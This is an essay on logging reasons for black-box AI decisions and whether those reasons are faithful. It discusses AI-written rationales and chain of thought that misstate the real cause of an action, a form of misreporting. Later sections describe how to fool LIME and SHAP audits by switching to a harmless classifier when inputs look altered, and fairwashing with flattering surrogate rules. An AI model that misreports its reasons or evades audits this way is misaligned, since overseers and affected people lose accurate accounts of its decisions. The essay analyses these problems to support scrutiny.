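# Rationale Layers on Black-Box AI and the Faithfulness of the Reasons They Log

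## What a rationale layer is and what it would have to get right

In a black-box AI system, people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. A bank may feed loan applications to a large neural network and get back "approve" or "refuse", while nobody at the bank, or at the firm that trained the network, can trace how a particular application led to a refusal. In a white-box system, such as a short list of if-then rules about income and past debts, people can follow and check the path from input to output. Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024), in *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the two terms to Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* of 1948, where they stood for types of mathematical model. In language processing, black boxes came with deep learning. Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Rationalization for explainable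 NLP*, describe how researchers moved from rules, decision trees and logistic regression to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand.

Organisations that use such networks still have to account for what the networks do. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns in *Lack of explainability and traceable rationale* that a firm unable to trace an output to a reason cannot justify the output to a regulator or a customer, and may miss errors and biases. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts that some organisations will choose a black box and asks them to consider whether the supplementary tools for explaining it suit their context.

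One such supplement leaves the network unchanged and adds a second component that records a statement of why the system took each action. That statement is the rationale, and "rationale layer" is a working term for the component, since the literature has no settled name for it.

AI rationalization is the closest technique to a rationale layer. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues introduced it in *Rationalization* (2017) as a way of explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and tried it on a program that plays the arcade game *Frogger*. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues renamed it rationale generation, partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. Ehsan and colleagues state in both papers that the generated sentences need not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

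Gurrapu and colleagues use "rationalization" more broadly, to mean any natural-language justification of a model's output, and propose "Rational AI" as the name of a subfield. Their definition includes both fragments copied from the input (extractive rationales) and newly written sentences (abstractive ones). The word "layer" has a precedent in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), which describes such explanations as "an abstraction layer for the model" that spares the user the algorithmic detail.

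### Access, mechanism and readable reasons

People use "white box" to mean access to a system's internals, a mechanism they can follow, or readable reasons attached to each decision. A system can have one of these without the others.

Auditors usually use "black box" to describe their level of access to a system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the intermediate results of the computation, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access gives some of these additions. Definitions of white-box access differ slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure, while Casper and colleagues put both in a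 separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that someone who examines the training set and all the weights and structure of a deep network will still not understand its specific decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. Publishing a language model's weights gives anyone who downloads them white-box access, but the model is just as complicated as before, so it is still a black box in the sense that matters for explaining its decisions.

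*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test for how much of a model a person must be able to follow. A human should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By that test, a very deep decision tree can do worse than a compact neural network. Interpretability therefore depends on the particular model and its size, and it is a matter of degree.

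A rationale layer supplies readable reasons, but neither access to the system's internals nor a mechanism that people can follow. The line between black box and white box seems to blur because the log puts a reason in plain English next to every action, which makes the system look a good deal like a white box to someone reading it. Some of the literature encourages this impression. Ehsan and colleagues wrote in 2017 of separate explaining models that "enable black-box models to become interpretable", and Gurrapu and colleagues hold that people can understand the reasoning behind a prediction simply by reading its rationale. Seifried (2025), in *The Reasoning Revolution*, welcomed an AI assistant's reasoning logs as finally explaining "why".

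A rationale layer that only observes a network and logs reasons for its outputs doesn't change the network's weights or computation, and nobody can trace more of that computation than before. If the reasons are true of the network, people learn something about how it works that they couldn't have learned by inspecting it. If they are not, people have only gained some text, and the network is still a black box. People can't tell which is the case from how readable the reasons are.

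Lipton points out that people also explain their decisions to one another even though the brain is a black box, and that the process that makes a decision may be distinct from the process that explains it.

### What the layer reads and when it writes

Rationale layers vary widely in how close they come to the computation they are supposed to explain. A layer's inputs limit what it can report, and an action can depend on a logged reason only if the layer writes that reason before the system acts.

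A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends, the activations are computed anew for each input. If the reason for refusing a particular loan left a trace inside the network, the trace is in the activations, but these are thousands of unlabeled numbers.

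Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. The model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time and computes each from all the text before it, so its reasoning becomes part of the input to its answer.

The table gives one log entry for each design. The entries about a loan are invented.

| What the layer reads | When it writes | Example of a log entry |
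|---|---|---|
| The system's inputs and outputs | After the action | "Refused. The system usually refuses applicants with recent missed payments." |
| The agent's state and action | After the action | "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." (Ehsan and colleagues, 2019) |
| The model's own text, as chain of thought | Before the action | "This looks like the right base for what the user is asking for." (Seifried) |
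| The model's own text, when someone asks it for a reason | After the action | "I refused because the income does not cover the repayments." |
| The model's activations | Before or after the action | "Active during the decision: missed payments, doubt about the employer." |

A layer that reads only inputs and outputs works with any system, including one whose owner keeps everything else secret. It can find patterns in what the system does, often by fitting a simpler model to its decisions, but it cannot observe how the system makes them.

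In the *Frogger* experiments of 2017, the generator translated an "internal" representation that consisted of the agent's position and the layout of the board before the move, the move itself, and the position and layout afterwards. These are facts about the game, and they don't include the values by which the agent ranked its possible moves. Ehsan and colleagues give an example of a more literal reason for this type of agent, "the action had the highest Q value given this state", where the Q value is the agent's estimate of the future reward that a move will bring. That reason is closer to the computation, but few people would find it helpful.

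With chain of thought, the same model acts and writes the log. Seifried, chief innovation officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had asked the assistant Claude to file some links and create a project in an online database. Two months later a colleague asked him why the entry existed, and he had forgotten. The saved conversation contained his request and Claude's reasoning about which database to use, written before it created anything. Claude had picked a different database from the one he named. Seifried took the text as the decision chain itself, and it plainly served him well as a record of what happened and in what order. He didn't test, or need to test, whether the choice of database depended on that text.

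A model can also write its reason after it acts, when a user or a logging program asks for one. This reason is a self-explanation too, but the model writes it with the action already in the transcript.

Only a layer that reads activations works directly from the model's computation. It usually does this with a verbalizer, a language model that turns another model's activations into text. Natural language autoencoders are one kind. Such a layer needs at least grey-box access, so an outside customer of a proprietary model normally cannot build one. The verbalizer is also a neural network, so the reader has to rely on a second black box to explain the first.

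A rationale is post hoc when the layer produces it after the decision, so the decision cannot have depended on it. Such a rationale can still describe the decision correctly. Writing a rationale before the action also doesn't guarantee that it influences the action. When a language model writes its reasoning and then acts, its input still includes the original request, so it can compute the action directly from the request, whatever the reasoning contains. Text from a verbalizer may appear before the action and still have no influence on it, if nothing in the system reads that text.

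DZone's *Why Your AI Agent's Logs Aren't Earning Trust*, an article for software developers, places chain of thought at the fourth level of a log and activations deeper still. It warns that chain of thought "may be confabulation", which is a fluent but false statement about causes or facts, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

### Plausible and faithful

The rest of the subject depends on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopted this distinction from earlier work and urged researchers to observe it more strictly. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. In a log of actions, a rationale is faithful if it names what actually caused the action.

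Suppose the bank's network has learned from old data that applications sent after midnight more often ended in default, and it refuses an application for this reason. The log entry "Refused: income too low for the repayments" would be plausible to most loan officers but unfaithful. The entry "Refused: form submitted at 00:40" would be faithful because it names the cause, but many readers would find it implausible and dismiss it as a software fault.

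The income entry might be true of lending, since low income does make default more likely, but it can still be wrong about the model. Rudin stresses that an explanation in this field concerns how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. A reader who knows the domain well can easily miss this difference, because they check the entry against what they know about the domain.

How a rationale layer is trained also matters. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. This training rewards text that resembles human explanations, so it favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this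 case, since it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

Some writers think an explanation can be worth having even if it isn't faithful. Páez compares the tools that explain AI models to the idealisations of natural science, which are literally false but help people understand. Lipton gives the example of a diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past cases, which may inform the doctor without showing how the model works. Both points seem right for teaching, or for helping someone get a feel for a system, but they are weaker for a log. People open a log to find out why a particular thing happened, often because it went wrong, and if the entry gives the wrong cause they will repair the wrong part.

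A rationale layer that reads activations, or writes its reason before the action, has a better chance of being faithful, but its faithfulness still has to be measured. Rudin relies more on design, and argues that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. These models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg are more wary, and their caution applies to rationale layers too. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. They recall that researchers had credited attention mechanisms with this property before later work cast doubt on it. Attention mechanisms are the parts of a network that weight some pieces of the input above others.

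Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. They call instead for measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A rationale layer would then be judged by how often, and under what conditions, the logged reason matches the computation that produced the action, and by whether someone who has only the log can tell which entries match.

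## Studies of how people judge generated reasons

Rationale generation's developers tested it mainly by asking people what they thought of the generated sentences. This suited a technique meant to explain a machine's behaviour as a person would. But the participants did not see the computation, so they could not judge whether the reasons matched it.

### From spoken remarks to generated sentences

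In *Frogger*, the player steers a frog between moving cars and then across a river on floating logs. Ehsan and colleagues treated explanation as translation from a description of the game into English. To get examples of the same moment in both forms, they asked 12 people in their first study to think aloud while playing. The players put their recordings through a transcription service and matched their own remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs.

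The researchers used these remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for particular situations in the game. The network learned from the generated sentences rather than directly from the remarks. The grammar gave the researchers a known correct answer for every situation, which unscripted speech would not have done.

Each rule applies to a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state of the game before a move, a is the move, and s₂ is the state afterwards. The grammar produced a sentence for every possible triple. The researchers set aside 20% of the examples under each rule for testing and duplicated the rest until each rule had 1,000. They also blanked out a random 30% of the board's rows in the training examples to keep the network from memorising them.

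An encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation, then learned to produce the sentence from the triple. The encoder turns the triple into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the decoder writes a sentence from that list, word by word.

Scoring was difficult because two sentences can fit the same situation but share few words. For each generated sentence, the researchers found the most similar sentence that the grammar could produce and looked up the rule behind it. They counted a match if the same rule had produced the test sentence. The network's accuracy was 0.777, 0.687 and 0.80 on maps with 25%, 50% and 75% obstacles. A baseline that always used the most common rule for the map scored 0.168, 0.204 and 0.178.

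These figures measure agreement with the researchers' rules for what a player would say, and the scoring does not consider how the agent chose its move. Because the network receives only the triple, an agent that moved at random would get the same sentence as a skilled one whenever it made the same move from the same position. Ehsan and colleagues state that rationales need not reflect the decision process, and they advise supplementing them with other techniques where someone needs a more accurate account.

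### Satisfaction and perceived quality

In the same paper, 53 adults compared three robots. They imagined being inside a protective dome and depending on the robots to fetch food across a version of the *Frogger* board. They watched videos of the robots succeeding and failing. All three robots moved identically, but one gave generated rationales, one announced its action ("I will move right"), and one displayed utility values, the scores this kind of agent uses to rank its moves.

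Participants ranked the rationalizing robot first most often and rated it significantly higher than the announcing robot (p = 0.0059) and the numerical robot (p < 0.001). One participant said the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot". The numerical robot, whose output was the closest of the three to an agent's computation, came last. The robots moved identically, so the ranking could only reflect how they expressed themselves. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, describes the goal of this stage as "an existence proof" that the technique could generate satisfactory rationales, and the results met that goal.

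For the 2019 follow-up, Ehsan and colleagues collected over 2,000 remarks from 60 players and trained the network on them without a grammar. Their focused-view generator concentrated on the area around the frog, while their complete-view generator used the whole board. In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: a generated one, one drawn at random from the players' remarks, and the remark three researchers had agreed was best. Participants rated how far each rationale gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the action and helped them understand it. The generated rationales beat the random ones on all four scales and fell short of the best human remarks. The researchers call the random baseline low and say that beating it only establishes that the sentences are not nonsense.

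The statement on understanding read, "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." But the moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no agent whose reasons the sentences could have described correctly. Participants rated the sentences anyway. Their comments suggest that they put themselves in the agent's place and asked whether they would have given the same reasons. This tests plausibility, which is also the word the paper uses for what the study established.

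In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions side by side. They preferred the complete-view rationales by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for explaining a failure, and by 45 to 18 for explaining unexpected behaviour. They described the complete-view agent as planning ahead and the focused-view agent as thinking only about the next step. But both sets of rationales accompanied the same moves, and the apparent difference in foresight came from how much of the board the text generator took as input. After a mistake, one participant wanted the fuller rationales to "fix a problem within that reasoning", but the agent had never done the reasoning that the rationales described.

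*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) points out that the *Frogger* work mostly measured perceived understanding. It instead measures how well people do a task with the help of rationales. This is a harder test of usefulness, but advice can be useful even if it misdescribes the system that gave it.

### Explanations tied to a car's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to connect the generated sentence to the system it explains. They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalization if it only justifies the behaviour afterwards. In their view, rationalizations can help passengers accept a self-driving car but are less useful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

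Their controller is a neural network that takes images from a dashboard camera and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. To do this, it computes an attention map, which gives each region of the image a weight. The weights add up to 1, and regions with higher weights have more influence on the prediction. A second network writes the explanation, such as "because the light is red". The researchers built three versions of it. With strong alignment, it uses the controller's own attention map. With weak alignment, it computes its own map, and training penalises differences from the controller's map. The rationalizing version also computes its own map, but without a penalty. All three versions also receive the controller's predictions.

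In one clip, the controller attended to a vehicle in front. The aligned versions produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalizing version produced "because it's turning to the right". Linking the explanation to the controller clearly improved the reason in this case.

Human judges rated the three methods about equally. Three judges rated each explanation for 250 clips, and at least two of them found it correct for 165 clips (66.0%) with weak alignment, 160 (64.0%) with rationalization and 156 (62.4%) with strong alignment. The differences are too small to rank the methods with any confidence, but strong alignment, which ties the explanation most closely to the controller, scored lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where something important might appear, such as a spot where a stop sign could be but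 isn't, and that this may confuse the text generator. If they are right, the judges marked strong alignment down partly because its explanations followed the controller.

The training sentences came from people who watched recordings of human drivers and wrote what the driver was doing and why, as a driving instructor might. So the network learned how observers explain human drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is "currently impossible" to get human explanations of what the controller was doing internally. Attention is only a partial guide to causes, since a region can have a high weight without affecting the output. The researchers describe a filtering step that would remove such regions but leave it for future work.

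### The comparison with human reasons

The case for rationalization relies on a comparison with people. Ehsan and colleagues observe that people sometimes lack conscious access to the reasons for their behaviour and come up with plausible ones when pressed. Listeners accept these reasons as some insight into the speaker's mind. The argument is that if we accept this from one another, an AI system need not explain itself any better.

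Psychologists have good evidence for the premise. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

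In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

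These findings show that people can explain their own actions sincerely and fluently and still be wrong, but not that such explanations are good enough for a log. People already distrust human reasons when much depends on them. An employer accused of discrimination cannot settle the matter with the hiring manager's own account, and an accident investigator checks the pilot's story against the flight recorder. Matching human reliability is therefore a low standard for a record meant to establish why something happened.

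The comparison also makes the generator look better than it should. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain themselves largely from shared beliefs about what causes what, and that they are right when the real cause is an obvious one. Those beliefs come from long experience of other people, so they are often right about people. But Ehsan and colleagues chose *Frogger* partly because learning algorithms do not learn to play it the way humans do, so a human player's explanation is a worse guess about the agent than about the player. The generator is also closer to a bystander than to the shopper, who was at least explaining her own choice, because it is a separate network describing a move it had no part in.

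Researchers can also run a program again on a slightly altered input, or record its activations, and compare the result with the stated reason, which they can't do with a shopper. We tolerate unreliable reasons from people partly because we have nothing better, but we often have better evidence about an AI system.

The argument is stronger for Ehsan and colleagues' purpose, which was to support rapport and quick communication between a robot and a non-expert working beside it. A rescue worker may need to know only that the robot is waiting for a gap in the traffic. If the robot crashes, engineers will need to know how it actually made its decision.

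### Whether reasons lead people to accept wrong answers

Studies with people can show what readers do after they read a reason. This matters for a rationale layer because a reader who is reassured by an entry may not look any further. People's ratings cannot establish that a rationale is faithful, because the experiment doesn't include a record of how the model reached its output to compare it with.

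Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictitious language model. The researchers produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer was correct, sometimes falsely, and asking it why, so every explanation was post hoc. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most participants could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

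| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Post hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | The model's own chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
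| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both experiments, a one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The rise for wrong answers was small, at 4.6 percentage points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each condition, so their difference comes to about four judgements in a hundred. They describe explanations as creating false trust, which they measure as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%, against 43.9% with a post hoc one). The figures for wrong answers in the 2025 experiment were high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

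That experiment found a much larger effect on curiosity. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, including an explanation reduced the likelihood of a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. A false log entry that discourages questions in this way is a problem.

Work from 2026 also found that explanations rarely help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with AI advice. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. Their decisions became more accurate, but the advice was right in 75% of cases, so following it more often would improve accuracy even if participants were no better at spotting mistakes.

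In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but how often they accepted a recommendation and how confident they felt did not change significantly. The paper concludes that the explanation served as a "reassurance cue".

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they had material to compare with the answer. Links to sources had this effect in the first experiment, and arguments on both sides had it in the second. Explanations that contradicted themselves had a similar effect in the first experiment. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

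Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as an AI system's verdict on a factual claim. Their 208 participants found the evidence more useful than anything else. They consulted it less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. Readers can therefore catch errors if they have a visible flaw or independent evidence to go on, but a fluently written reason in a log may give them neither.

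Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured which flaws people notice. They took sound chains of reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures, gave some of them one kind of error each, and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained a mistake. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of the sound chains. A confident tone made people notice fewer errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82).

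Overlooking missing steps is a problem because Park and colleagues also found that they are the most frequent error in reasoning that models produce without prompting from an experimenter. A careful reader could in principle find all of these errors by comparing the text with the picture. An unfaithful rationale may contain no such error. The applicant whom the bank refused for applying after midnight may really have a low income, in which case the log entry that cites it contains no error for the loan officer to find.

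Most of these experiments varied whether the answer was correct, which is separate from whether the explanation was faithful, because a correct answer can come with a false account of how it was produced. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that addresses faithfulness more directly. People who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was faithful or unfaithful.

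Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the text they read had helped them understand how the AI, DeepSeek R1, reached its answer. Participants said yes in 56.5% of cases after reading R1's own chain of thought, and in 83.0% after reading a post hoc justification by a different model that had played no part in producing the answer.

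## Why matching a model's decisions does not reveal its reasons

Readers cannot tell from a logged reason whether it is faithful, so someone has to check it against the black box. The easiest check uses only the black box's decisions. A developer collects past inputs and the black box's decisions on them, then fits a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to those decisions. The rationale layer logs the surrogate's rule as the reason for each action.

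Developers usually score a surrogate by its fidelity, which is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. For a black box b, a surrogate c and a set of cases X, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, write this as

fidelity(c) = (1/|X|) · Σ 𝟙[c(x) = b(x)], summed over every case x in X

where |X| is the number of cases and the term 𝟙[…] is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. The word "fidelity" sounds like "faithfulness", but it only compares answers. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons.

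### A loan model that ignores income

Suppose a bank's network decides loan applications by postcode alone, and the bank does not know this. People in wealthier postcodes mostly earn more, so in 95 of the 100 logged decisions, income and postcode favour the same decision. In the other five they conflict, as when a well-paid applicant lives in a poor district.

A rationale layer fits the rule "approve if income is high" and logs "income" as the reason every time. The rule matches 95 decisions, so its fidelity is 0.95, and most loan officers would find the entries convincing. But all 100 entries are unfaithful, including the 95 where the rule gives the right answer. Changing one input at a time makes this plain:

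| Change to each application | Decisions that would change if income were the cause | Decisions that do change |
|---|---|---|
| Flip income, keep postcode | 100 | 0 |
| Flip postcode, keep income | 0 | 100 |

A refused applicant who reads "income too low" may take a second job and reapply from the same address, and the bank will refuse her again. The surrogate may also stop matching the network's decisions. If the bank expands into a region where high and low incomes are equally common in every postcode, fidelity will fall to about 0.5, although the network has not changed.

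A model's outputs on observed cases are not enough to determine what caused those outputs. In this log, only the five conflicting cases are evidence against income. Without them, the surrogate would have a fidelity of 1, and the log would fit a network that uses postcode, income, or both. A longer log would not help if income and postcode always varied together in it. To distinguish these possibilities, someone has to find cases where income and postcode do not vary together, or create such cases and run the network on them.

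### Running the model on altered inputs

The best-known explanation tools do create such cases. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. The explanation ξ(x) of the decision on an input x is

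ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, usually linear ones. L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f in the neighbourhood of x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features that g uses. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the g with the lowest total. For linear models, L is a weighted squared error:

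L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is the same copy in a form people can read, such as a list of which words are present. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets further from x.

On the loan network, LIME would vary income and postcode separately. The output would follow postcode every time, so the fitted model would give postcode a large weight and income almost none. LIME would therefore avoid the mistake in the example, because it tests the network on combinations of income and postcode that are rare in the log.

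Experiments support this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most 10 features for any one product review, so they knew which features mattered, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of them. They also built a deliberately bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted this classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

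Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. If the black box behaves in a complicated way even close to x, there may be no linear model that is faithful to it there. An explanation made of image patches cannot express a cue such as sepia tone, which is a property of the whole image.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the input's features. SHAP assigns each feature its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added, a rule from game theory.

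The result depends on how SHAP fills in the features it has not yet added. Conditional SHAP uses values that usually accompany the known ones, while interventional SHAP does not account for such correlations. Suppose the loan pattern holds over a large population, with half of all applicants approved and the conflicting cases split evenly. One approved applicant has a high income and a favourable postcode. Her prediction is 1 and the average is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 among her features.

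In the conditional version, knowing only that her income is high raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.95. Income therefore contributes 0.45 if SHAP adds it first and nothing if SHAP adds it after postcode, for an average of 0.225. Postcode contributes 0.5 if added first and 0.05 if added after income, for an average of 0.275. Income thus gets 45% of the credit for a decision it did not influence. In the interventional version, income gets 0 and postcode gets the full 0.5.

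*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the interventional version the natural one for debugging and finding mechanisms, and the conditional version for measuring how well a feature predicts the output. A log of reasons needs the interventional version. The conditional version can still help an investigator, because credit for a feature with no direct effect may reveal that the model uses a proxy for it, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. In redlining, the classic case, lenders turn down whole districts and so turn down the racial groups who live there.

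Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way but suggested treating features as independent to make the computation practical, which gives the interventional version. This version runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur in reality, and the model may behave differently on those than on real cases.

### Explanations built to mislead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner could exploit these unrealistic inputs. They trained a detector to distinguish real cases from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes, and used it to switch between two classifiers:

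e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real applicants get decisions from the biased classifier f, while LIME and SHAP mostly collect outputs from the harmless classifier ψ.

The researchers tried this attack on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, crime figures for 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier used race alone for the first two datasets and gender alone for the third. The harmless classifier used an invented feature unrelated to race for the first two and the loan rate as a percentage of income for the third. The attack succeeded when the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important feature in the explanation.

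| Data | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Agreement with the biased classifier (LIME attack / SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% / 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% / 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% / 80% |

For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's weight on race from −0.42 to 0 and its weight on the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. The original weight on race is also evidence that LIME had worked properly on the undisguised classifier.

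SHAP was harder to fool. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool it, and a classifier disguised from SHAP lost some of its bias. When the harmless classifier used two invented features, the attack removed race from first place in SHAP's explanations for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. The attack also needs a fairly accurate detector, and anyone who could read the code would find the switch. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend against the attack. An honest bank has no such switch, so these results matter mainly when the owner of the black box has something to hide and gives auditors access only to its inputs and outputs.

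A dishonest owner can also leave the black box alone and look for a flattering surrogate. Aïvodji and colleagues call this fairwashing, which they define as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · K

Error is the share of cases in which the rules disagree with the black box. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions. K is the number of rules, and β and λ set how much fairness and brevity count. The program produced 50 rule lists for each setting, and an owner could pick the most convenient one.

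On US census data, the black box predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.058 and a fidelity of 0.908. On criminal records, they reduced unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080, but with a fidelity of only 0.748. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the census black box and the least important in the census rule list.

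An auditor could detect this kind of fairwashing fairly easily by calculating the gap between men and women from the black box's own decisions, which would give the original 0.13. The measure of unfairness depends only on the decisions, so a rule list that matched all of the black box's decisions would be exactly as unfair. The improvement on the census data therefore has to come from the 9.2% of cases where the rule list and the black box disagree.

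Fairwashing a single decision is easier than fairwashing a whole model, because the surrogate has only one output to match. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women whom the black box had rejected. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same outcome and had zero unfairness among similar people. A rationale layer that writes a separate reason for each action is just as unconstrained, because many rules fit any one decision.

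### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, starting from the claim that explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same function, and people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who doesn't know which entries are wrong can't trust any of them.

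This part of the argument applies only to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A faithful rationale only has to name what caused one action. For example, the sentence "this applicant would have been approved at a different postcode" can be entirely true of a network with millions of weights, even though it leaves almost all of the network undescribed.

Rudin's second argument, which the loan example illustrates, is stronger. An explanation can agree with a black box almost perfectly and still use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS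 may not depend on race beyond those correlations. If so, relying on a surrogate can lead people to wrongly accuse a model of bias, as well as to wrongly clear it. She suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Rudin thinks the usual objection to giving up black boxes, that they are more accurate, is often untrue, especially for structured data (tables with meaningful columns such as age or income). When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped her team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

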